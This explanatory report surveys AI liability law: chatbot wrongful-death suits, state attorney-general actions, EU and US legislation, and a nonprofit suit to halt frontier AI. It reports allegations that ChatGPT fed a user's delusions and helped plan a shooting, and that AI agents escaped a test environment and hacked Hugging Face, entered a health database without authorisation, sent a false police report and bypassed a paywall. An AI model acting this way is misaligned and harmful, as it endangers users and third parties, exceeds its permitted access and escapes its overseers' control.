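In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates say that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. First County Bank sued in state court on behalf of Adams's estate, and that case is now part of the coordinated proceeding. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court on 29 December 2025.

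In April 2026, the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the second suit or pause it until the state case was over. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, since it centres on the killing and the federal case on the suicide. Seeborg has to apply state tort law, and where California's highest court has not ruled, he must predict what it would do. Federal judges dropped the privity requirement in Mississippi cases by making such predictions, several years before the state's own court did.

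Victims of mass shootings have a harder argument because the shooter was a stranger to them. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of those killed, says ChatGPT helped the accused man plan the attack and should have alerted someone. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to throw out a suit over the shooting, saying it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn.

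That defence is weaker in the suits over Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where a shooter attacked a school on 10 February 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning", and the company has acknowledged that it did not tell the police. Families filed seven suits in April. In September, more plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI's public relations officials had overruled safety staff who wanted to report the account, an allegation the company disputes (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

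People are not usually liable for failing to prevent someone else's crime, and the exceptions depend on a special relationship. In the best-known exception, *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court held that a psychotherapist who learns that a patient is a serious danger to somebody must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A court could extend that duty to a chatbot company that had read and flagged a user's conversations. Extending it to a company that had noticed nothing would be a much bigger step, because it would require companies to monitor every user and so reduce privacy.

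### The attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the eight new suits as coordinated, with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages.

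Their main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not, particularly for children. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Florida relies on its statute against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

A deception claim avoids most of the difficulties facing the Raines. The company can be liable for misleading people about ChatGPT whether the chatbot is a product or a service, and a state can seek penalties without proving what caused a particular death. State attorneys general had just reached a large settlement with Meta in August on similar complaints. Nine state courts will consider many of the same allegations in parallel, so they may disagree, and their rulings will concern the wording of statutes more than the common law of injuries.

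### Which claims need a reversal

The table sorts the open questions and applies the earlier ranges of 3 to 15 years for an extension and 15 to 35 years for a reversal, counted from the first serious suit or ruling on each point.

| Open question | Kind of change | Starting point | Range for a leading or binding decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to users, design defects, warnings | Extension | 2024 (*Garcia*) | 2027 to 2039 |
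| Software as a product in general | Reversal | 2023 (social media rulings) | 2038 to 2058 |
| Liability for a user's suicide | Reversal | 2024 (*Garcia*) | 2039 to 2059 |
| Liability for a third party's crime | Reversal | 2025 (the Adams estate's suit) | 2040 to 2060 |
| Purely financial loss | Reversal | 2025 (the November suits) | 2040 to 2060 |

The first row is the most secure because courts have been applying duty, design and warning rules to new things for a century, and Conway needed only a general principle of Florida law to find a duty. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts the first appeal rulings before the end of the decade, toward the early end of the range.

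The later dates are less reliable because plaintiffs can sometimes reframe a claim that would require reversing precedent as one that only extends it. Judges who assess one feature at a time don't have to say that software in general is a product, or that the older cases were wrong. If other courts adopt this method, the second row could belong with the first, and whether software in general is a product might stay unsettled for decades without hurting many plaintiffs.

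Courts have traditionally treated a suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions for hospitals and jailers who had the person in their care. The plaintiffs have another argument, because helping someone die by suicide is a crime in California, and breaking a criminal statute can itself count as negligence. Four of the eight original cases use this kind of argument, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Whether a statute written for people applies to a company's software is unclear.

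The last row may be the hardest. Tech Justice Law's *Seven "AI Delusional Disorder" Cases* (2025) lists debt and damaged professional reputations among the harms. Plaintiffs who also suffered a psychological injury can probably claim the debt as a consequence of it. Someone who only lost money by following a chatbot's bad tax advice would face the economic loss rule.

### One model and one lawsuit

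The Raines' case allows a direct comparison between the pace of litigation and the pace of the technology.

| Date | Event | Months since GPT-4o's release |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o | 0 |
| 11 April 2025 | Adam Raine dies | 11 |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | 15 |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | 15 |
| 3 February 2026 | Murphy pauses the coordinated cases | 21 |
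| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT | 21 |
| 4 August 2026 | Schulman appoints the plaintiffs' lead lawyers | 27 |
| Early December 2026 | No reported ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product | 31 |

OpenAI released GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, nineteen days before the Raines sued. It withdrew GPT-4o less than six months after they filed, while the case was on hold. The suit has been running for fifteen months, as long as the gap between the two models, and the court has not yet reached the main legal question. Smaller updates come much more often, but even if only new generations counted and they kept coming every fifteen months, about two would arrive if extending product liability to chatbots took three years, and twelve if it took fifteen.

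The Raines can still recover damages even though GPT-4o has been withdrawn, and a ruling about memory or human mannerisms would apply to any later model that has them. People are still filing suits over GPT-4o, including Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian who sued in June 2026. Lines also wants the court to order safeguards for other users, according to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), but an order about GPT-4o alone would come too late to protect anyone on ChatGPT.

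Courts can move much faster when the request is narrow. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Within about a week, a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, and the judge did not have to decide whether ChatGPT was a product.

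## Legislating on AI liability in Europe and the United States

European legislators have classified all software as a product in a directive that applies from 9 December 2026, a little over four years after its proposal. California's courts have not yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product. Some American states have taken less than a year to pass narrower rules on AI liability, but Congress had passed none by early December 2026.

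### From thalidomide to 1985

A directive is an EU law that sets a result member states must reach but leaves each of them to write it into national law, a step called transposition. The thalidomide disaster led to the first Product Liability Directive. The West German company Grünenthal sold the drug as a mild sedative from 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. By the usual estimate, it caused severe birth defects, often missing or shortened limbs, in about 10,000 babies worldwide. Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961.

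Parents who sued had to prove that a manufacturer had been negligent, at a time when drug companies did not routinely test for harm to unborn children. In Britain the families settled with Distillers, which had sold the drug there, so no court ruled on whether it had been negligent. In September 1976 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed making producers strictly liable.

Governments argued over the draft for nine years. The hardest question, which thalidomide had raised, was whether a producer should pay for a defect that nobody could have discovered when it sold the product. The Commission's draft would have made it pay. Britain was among the opponents, and the final text of July 1985 gave producers a "development risk" defence for such defects, though each state could choose to leave it out. Thalidomide had prompted the law, but in states that kept the defence, the maker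 of a similar drug could argue that it owed nothing.

Under the 1985 directive, an injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Member states had until July 1988 to write the directive into national law. Britain, Greece and Italy met the deadline, Ireland passed its statute in 1991, and France took until 1998.

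Counting from when Grünenthal withdrew the drug, Europe took 24 years to adopt strict liability and 27 to reach the deadline for applying it. The 24 years is near the middle of the 15 to 35 years that courts have needed to reverse a doctrine. American judges took 19 years, and most states had followed them two years before the Commission made its first proposal.

### Software becomes a product

The 1985 directive defined a product as any movable thing, and included electricity. In 1988 the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that this definition covered software, but its opinion did not bind courts, and lawyers argued about the point for more than thirty years.

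The EU's Court of Justice came close to the question in 2021, in a case against an Austrian newspaper. The paper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. American judges had reached the same result thirty years earlier in the mushroom encyclopedia case.

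The Commission proposed a replacement in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, the new directive was signed in October 2024 and entered into force that December, leaving member states two years to transpose it.

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* covers software whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and it treats AI developers as manufacturers. It exempts free, open-source software supplied non-commercially. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after the sale. A company remains responsible for as long as it controls the software, including for failing to supply security updates.

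The new directive covers medically recognised psychological injury as well as physical injury, which matters for claims like those against OpenAI. It does not cover purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses that its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures somebody, but not if the agent only loses their money.

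The drafters kept the principle from the horseradish case that information is not a product. A European judge may therefore have to decide whether a chatbot's harmful reply is a defect in the software or merely information, a question Conway left open in *Garcia*.

### How a claimant would prove a case

Suppose a family in Lithuania sues a chatbot company over a son's diagnosed psychological illness. If the family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant material, such as its safety tests. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

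If the company refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. It presumes the same if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the illness if illnesses of that kind are typical of such a defect.

Another presumption applies when the family has seen the company's evidence and still faces "excessive difficulties", especially because the technology is complex. The family then needs to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

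Developers cannot explain why a model produces particular words. This may hurt plaintiffs in California, but it would help them in Europe, where it is good evidence that the case is too complex for ordinary proof. OpenAI could still rebut the presumption with the causation argument it has made against the Raines.

The disclosure rules may matter more than the presumptions in countries where litigants can rarely obtain their opponents' files. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that Belgium's government acknowledges that the disclosure duty goes beyond the country's existing rules. Finland and Sweden have drafted an easier test than "excessive difficulties", although member states may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive unless it allows them to. Judges will have to decide whether those drafts are valid.

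### Three countries on time

By late summer 2026, three of the 27 member states had finished transposing the directive. Hungary did so in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Twelve others had drafts, and Reed Smith expected Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps but had not published a draft. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

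Austria published a draft in the autumn and took comments until 12 November. Januschewsky (2026) pointed out in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian parliament had still not received a government bill five days before the deadline. Januschewsky, who was about to release an email app built with an AI coding tool, argued that the new directive matters more to small software businesses than the EU's AI Act.

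Missing the deadline can leave injured people worse off, because in general nobody can rely on an untransposed directive in a suit against a private company. National judges must interpret existing statutes in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, and a claimant may be able to sue the state for the delay. An Austrian hurt by software in 2027 could still have a weaker claim than a Hungarian hurt by the same program.

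After a late correction, the new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. A chatbot released in November 2026 would therefore fall under the 1985 rules until its maker substantially updates it, which counts as a new release. Companies replace their models often, so AI products should come under the new rules fairly quickly.

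Britain will have no such date, since it left the EU before the new directive existed. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which transposed the first directive, probably does not cover cloud software or the large models behind chatbots, according to the law firm Hausfeld's *Old Law, New Tech*. An official group of legal experts, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, concluded that English law needs no new regime for AI because contract and negligence law are adequate. A British family in the Raines' position would have to prove carelessness, though the Taskforce may be right about most claims.

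### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission had proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, on the same day in September 2022. It would have helped people who sue for negligence, which is often the only claim available against a business that uses someone else's AI. It would also have covered kinds of harm that product liability leaves out, such as discrimination against a job applicant by recruitment software.

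Such a claimant may be able to prove that the employer was careless and that the software rejected them, but not that the carelessness led to the rejection. Under the proposal, a court would have presumed that link if the carelessness was reasonably likely to have affected the software's output. The proposal would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The claimant would still have had to prove fault unless a company withheld evidence.

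The proposal was modest and had few enthusiastic supporters. The European Parliament had asked in 2020 for strict liability for high-risk AI, so its more ambitious members thought the draft too weak. Business groups thought it unnecessary on top of the AI Act and the new product rules. The draft borrowed its definitions from the AI Act, so work on it largely waited for that law, which passed only in 2024. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, attributes the withdrawal to a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

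The subject came up again in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a debate that October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act. The centre-right, led on this issue by the Swedish member Arba Kokalari, replied that the AI Act was enough. The Act lets regulators fine companies but gives victims no right to compensation.

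The new Product Liability Directive would not help Hugging Face either, because it compensates only individuals, and only for products that have reached the market. These agents were still being tested. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that such incidents show that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected. The Dutch Green politician Kim van Sparrentak wants an act that covers testing and development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

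### Bills in Congress

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers in federal court. Developers could be held liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product or, under strict liability, an unreasonably dangerous defect.

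This bill would settle some questions that might take courts decades. Its definition of harm includes financial loss, so the economic loss rule would not block a claim. Its definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not avoid liability by showing that nobody intended what the model did. Contract terms that waive these rights would have no effect. National Law Review also reads the bill as ruling out a defence under Section 230.

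The bill would leave some hard points to judges. Plaintiffs would still have to show that the product was a direct enough cause of a suicide or a killing. The design provisions are also awkwardly drafted. They require proof that a reasonable alternative design existed for careless design claims but not for strict liability claims. A well-advised plaintiff would plead strict liability and argue that no such proof was necessary.

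By August 2026 the AI LEAD Act had gained two more sponsors and no recorded votes, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation.

Hawley returned to the subject after the summer's hacking incidents. On 30 September 2026 he chaired a Senate hearing on AI agents and argued that the makers of a recklessly built agent should answer for the damage. The next day, he and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes two routes to liability, each both civil and criminal:

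- An operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent cause damage recklessly.
- A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

The developer's route addresses a gap that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described at the hearing. Hacking laws generally require proof of intent, which is hard to find when no person decided to attack. Ohm praised the common law as flexible enough for new situations, but he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the panel stressed competition with China instead. The day before the hearing, President Trump had met AI executives, who signed a safety commitment that he called "morally binding".

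Two other proposals were still drafts. In October the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan circulated the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a broader discussion draft on frontier AI with one Republican supporter, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start (*The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer, December 2026).

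Another of Hawley's bills, the GUARD Act, has advanced further. It would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime for a company's chatbot to solicit a minor to commit self-harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026 while parents of children who had died watched, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office. The bill's criminal penalties would punish companies but would not compensate families.

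### What the states have passed

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada tried a similar argument in 2024, when it suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected it. That year, Utah barred businesses from excusing deceptive statements in consumer protection cases by blaming generative AI.

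AB 316 probably changed little, because courts were already unlikely to accept the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Its main use is to spare plaintiffs the cost of arguing the point up to an appeal court. Defendants may still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that the plaintiff was partly at fault.

SB 243, which California passed at the same time, does more for families. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children that they are talking to a machine. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Megan Garcia supported the bill, which took effect about 14 months after she sued Character Technologies.

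Florida has proposed more than it has enacted. In December 2025, Governor Ron DeSantis announced an AI bill of rights that included parental controls over chatbots. About six months later, the state had not implemented it, according to Rinkerman's *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026). The attorney general, who is already suing OpenAI, wants a law for cases where chatbots take part in crimes. Companies would face heavy fines, payments to victims and an outside monitor, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

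### When a statute stops the courts

Legislators can also stop a line of judge-made law from developing. Federal preemption can do this even when the statute never mentions lawsuits. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst inside Charles Riegel during a heart procedure, and he sued its maker under New York's common law. Congress had barred states in 1976 from adding their own "requirements" for medical devices. In 2008 the U.S. Supreme Court held, by eight to one, that the duties judges impose in tort cases are requirements too. Because federal regulators had approved the catheter before it went on sale, Riegel's claims failed.

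Section 230 began with a much smaller case. In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, wrote on its bulletin board that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for libel. A federal judge had ruled in 1991 that a rival service, CompuServe, was not liable for posts it did not review. Prodigy did screen posts and advertised itself as suitable for families, so in *Stratton Oakmont v Prodigy*, decided in May 1995, a New York trial judge treated it as a publisher, like a newspaper. The two rulings left services that tried to remove harmful posts more exposed to liability than those that ignored them.

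The ruling bound no other court, and an appeal court might have reversed it. Two members of Congress, the Republican Chris Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden, introduced a bill within weeks rather than wait for an appeal. It became law in February 1996, less than nine months after the judgment. Under Section 230, an online service is not treated as the publisher of what others post, and it does not lose that protection by moderating.

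Judges then read Section 230 broadly. In 1995 someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who received many threats. He said the company was slow to act after he complained. At common law, a bookseller that knows it is selling a libel can be liable for it. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 ruled out this kind of liability as well. That removed the usual way for courts to work out, case by case, what a platform should do after a warning. Design claims, like those in the social media cases, began to avoid this bar only a quarter of a century later.

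Section 230 solved the problem Congress faced, and the internet companies that followed benefited greatly from it. Its drawback was that it locked in the rule before anyone knew what platforms would become.

Congress may face the same choice over AI. In March 2026 the White House published legislative recommendations that called for a federal framework to prevent a "fragmented patchwork of state regulations" (quoted in Rinkerman). The recommendations would preserve states' general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, but would stop states from regulating AI development or penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct with their models. If courts treated damages as a penalty, the last of these limits could end lawsuits like the one over the shooting at Florida State University, and the Riegel case gives plaintiffs reason to worry about the wording.

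The White House cannot override state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order against those laws did not repeal any of them, and Senator Chris Murphy's office has announced a bill to undo the order (*Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*). The liability bills mostly leave state law in place. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, and Transformer reports that the SAFE AI Act draft would not override stronger state laws.

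### The legislative clock

The table shows the time from each enacted law's formal proposal to the date it took effect. For the directives, the end date is the deadline for member states to transpose them.

| Law | Proposed | In effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Product Liability Directive | September 1976 | July 1988 | 11 years 10 months |
| Section 230 | June 1995 | February 1996 | 7 months |
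| Utah's rule on blaming generative AI | January 2024 | May 2024 | 4 months |
| California's AB 316 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 11 months |
| California's SB 243 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 11 months |
| New Product Liability Directive | September 2022 | December 2026 | 4 years 2 months |

The laws that passed quickly were narrow, and each needed only one legislature. The European ones replaced a whole body of rules in many countries at once. Even so, the new directive took four years, which is close to the low end of the 3 to 15 years that courts need to extend a rule. Courts would probably need far longer to treat software in general as a product.

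These times leave out the proposals that never became law, just as the averages for courts leave out the rules judges kept. Eleven prominent proposals since 2022 were meant to change who can sue over AI, or on what terms. Four became law: the new directive, AB 316, SB 243 and Utah's rule. Two failed: the AI Liability Directive and a 2023 bill by Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. The remaining five, four in Congress and the Florida attorney general's, were still pending in early December 2026.

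Congress has therefore passed nothing on this list. Any bill it has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Durbin, the lead sponsor of the AI LEAD Act, is retiring from the Senate that day.

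## Catastrophic harm: the suit to halt frontier AI development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco judge to stop five companies from building more capable AI systems. Unlike the families suing over chatbots, who want compensation for deaths and illnesses, these plaintiffs want an order to prevent a disaster that may never happen. Judges have occasionally granted such orders on a far smaller scale, against a waste dump or an outdoor trial of engineered bacteria.

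### Four nonprofits and five developers

Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026.

According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the order would bar each company from developing or deploying a system more capable than its best one on the day of filing. It would also bar companies from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable systems on their own. The article reports that the companies could keep selling the models they already had.

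The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, so plaintiffs can use the statute to enforce rules found elsewhere. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves
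- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain

The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance, a common-law wrong that California wrote into its civil code in 1872. It covers conduct that endangers health or interferes with the use of property across a community. In 2017 a California appeals court used it to make three companies that had promoted lead paint decades earlier help pay to remove it from homes. Lead paint was already poisoning children by then, whereas most of the harm in the AI suit has yet to happen.

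The plaintiffs do describe some past events. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. It alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked the company's platform, and that OpenAI found out only days later. It also alleges that agents from OpenAI or Anthropic:

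- tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library
- gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database
- sent a false report to the Philadelphia police
- got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data

These are allegations, but OpenAI has acknowledged the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic has acknowledged the Philadelphia one. The harm so far looks modest. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the false police tip was marked as spam.

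The plaintiffs quote the defendants' executives to show that worse harm could follow. In 2015 Sam Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and in 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Such statements make it awkward for the companies to call the danger fanciful, but they give little evidence of which model would cause the harm, or when.

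In his analysis of the complaint, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026), the commentator Pascal Hetzscholdt thinks the plaintiffs have good evidence of risk but a much weaker case for the order they seek. He objects that they treat incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it, and notes that nobody can fully predict how aircraft or medicines will behave either. That comparison partly helps the plaintiffs, because regulators must approve aircraft and medicines before companies can sell them.

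Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The day after the filing, Bot Mutiny found no court response or ruling. California gives defendants 30 days to answer after they are served, so no answer was due before mid-December.

Several states want similar orders. In September, Florida asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October. The eight states that sued in October want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

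The companies also face a federal suit over the opposite conduct. Four subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down (Tanaka, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact*, 2026).

### What a judge needs before acting early

A plaintiff who wins a tort suit normally receives money for an injury that has already happened. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a defendant who disobeys can be fined or jailed for contempt. To get a permanent injunction in California, a plaintiff must ordinarily prove the legal wrong, show that it is likely to continue or recur, and show that money would be an inadequate remedy. In deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial, a judge weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime.

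The nonprofits can easily show that money would be an inadequate remedy, since no payment makes up for a catastrophe. The Unfair Competition Law also expressly lets judges restrain someone who "proposes to engage" in a forbidden practice. But lawyers were doubtful about this kind of case even before the nonprofits sued, as the full headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* showed in September.

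One obstacle is standing, the requirement that a plaintiff have a sufficient stake in the dispute. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The nonprofits say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI (Associated Press, *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models*, 2026).

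That theory has a fair chance in California. In 2023 the state's highest court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because its staff had spent time responding to an Aetna policy, as long as they had not spent that time preparing the lawsuit. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from opponents of an abortion drug, holding that an organisation cannot give itself standing by spending money. The nonprofits are therefore better off in state court. In September a federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court, finding that federal law had not displaced state law so completely as to turn Florida's claims into federal ones (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law blocks those claims.

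Proving that harm is likely enough is harder. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2010, holding that "speculative fear of future harm" did not give them standing. The AI plaintiffs have a better case because the AI companies have publicly warned of danger, which the collider's physicists denied, and some of the companies' AI agents have already broken into other people's systems.

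*Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981) is a more encouraging precedent for the plaintiffs. A company had buried toxic chemicals above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois, with the state's permission. Nobody had been hurt, but experts testified that the ground would sink and let the chemicals escape. The Illinois Supreme Court found a dangerous probability of harm, which was the standard it required, and ordered the company to close the site and remove the waste. Justice Ryan agreed with the result but thought the required probability should fall as the possible harm becomes more severe.

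Ryan's rule would help the nonprofits, because a small chance of killing everyone might be enough. Under the majority's stricter rule, they would need experts who can explain how the next models would cause a disaster, as the Wilsonville experts could for the mine. An executive's rough probability estimate would not provide that explanation. Neither opinion binds a California judge.

The evidence of escapes would more easily support a narrower order, such as a ban on testing agents with live internet access. Judges have cut back broad requests before. In 1984 the activist Jeremy Rifkin persuaded a federal judge to block a University of California experiment that would have released genetically engineered bacteria outdoors, because the government had not properly assessed the environmental risks. The judge also barred the government from approving any other such experiment. An appeals court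 upheld the first order and lifted the second.

The order the nonprofits seek would also be difficult to supervise. A judge would have to decide whether a new model that might be better at programming and worse at something else was "more capable" than an old one. Companies can also make an existing model more useful by giving it better tools, without training anything. Since the order would bind only five developers, a judge would have to consider whether stopping them would reduce the danger or just let others take the lead.

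California judges may decline to hear an Unfair Competition Law case if enforcing an order would be too burdensome and a better remedy exists. An appeals court did so in 2007 in a dispute over nursing home staffing, which it thought a state agency was better placed to handle. The AI companies could cite that decision, but no agency sets limits on how capable a model may be, so the plaintiffs can reply that no other body is better placed to handle the problem.

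### When lawsuits control risk badly

Even without an injunction, the prospect of paying damages might make AI companies careful. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared letting injured people sue afterwards with having a regulator set safety rules beforehand, and identified four considerations that determine which works better.

Liability lets a company choose its own precautions, which makes sense if the company understands its activity better than an official could. That is usually true, and AI developers know more about their models than any government does. Their advantage is smaller for catastrophic risks, because they cannot fully explain their models' behaviour. Governments may also know more than a software company about biological weapons, and only a regulator could compare incidents across all developers.

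A company cannot pay more in damages than it has, so it has little financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. Severe AI harm could exceed the assets of even a very large developer.

Shavell thought injurers often escape lawsuits because the harm is spread thinly over many people, takes years to appear, or is hard to trace to its source. All three could apply to AI. An agent that breaks into a thousand databases may cost each owner too little to justify hiring a lawyer, and victims of a cyberattack may never learn which company's model carried it out. Nobody could sue after the worst outcome the plaintiffs describe, because it would leave no survivors.

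Regulators cost money every year, whereas courts cost money only when somebody is hurt. This normally favours liability, but the advantage is smaller with AI, because a regulator would have only a few leading developers to watch and lawsuits after a mass disaster are very expensive. A 2005 RAND Corporation study estimated that Americans with asbestos claims had received only about 42 cents of every dollar that defendants and insurers spent on the litigation.

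For ordinary accidents, Shavell thought that knowledge and administrative costs generally favour liability, while injurers' inability to pay and the chance that they won't be sued favour regulation. For catastrophic AI risk, the first two factors favour liability less strongly, and the last two favour regulation more strongly.

### One percent of a trillion dollars

Suppose a company's next model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is

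0.01 × $1,000 billion = $10 billion.

Now suppose that the company is worth $50 billion. If the disaster happens, its victims can collect at most $50 billion, so the company's expected payment is

0.01 × $50 billion = $0.5 billion.

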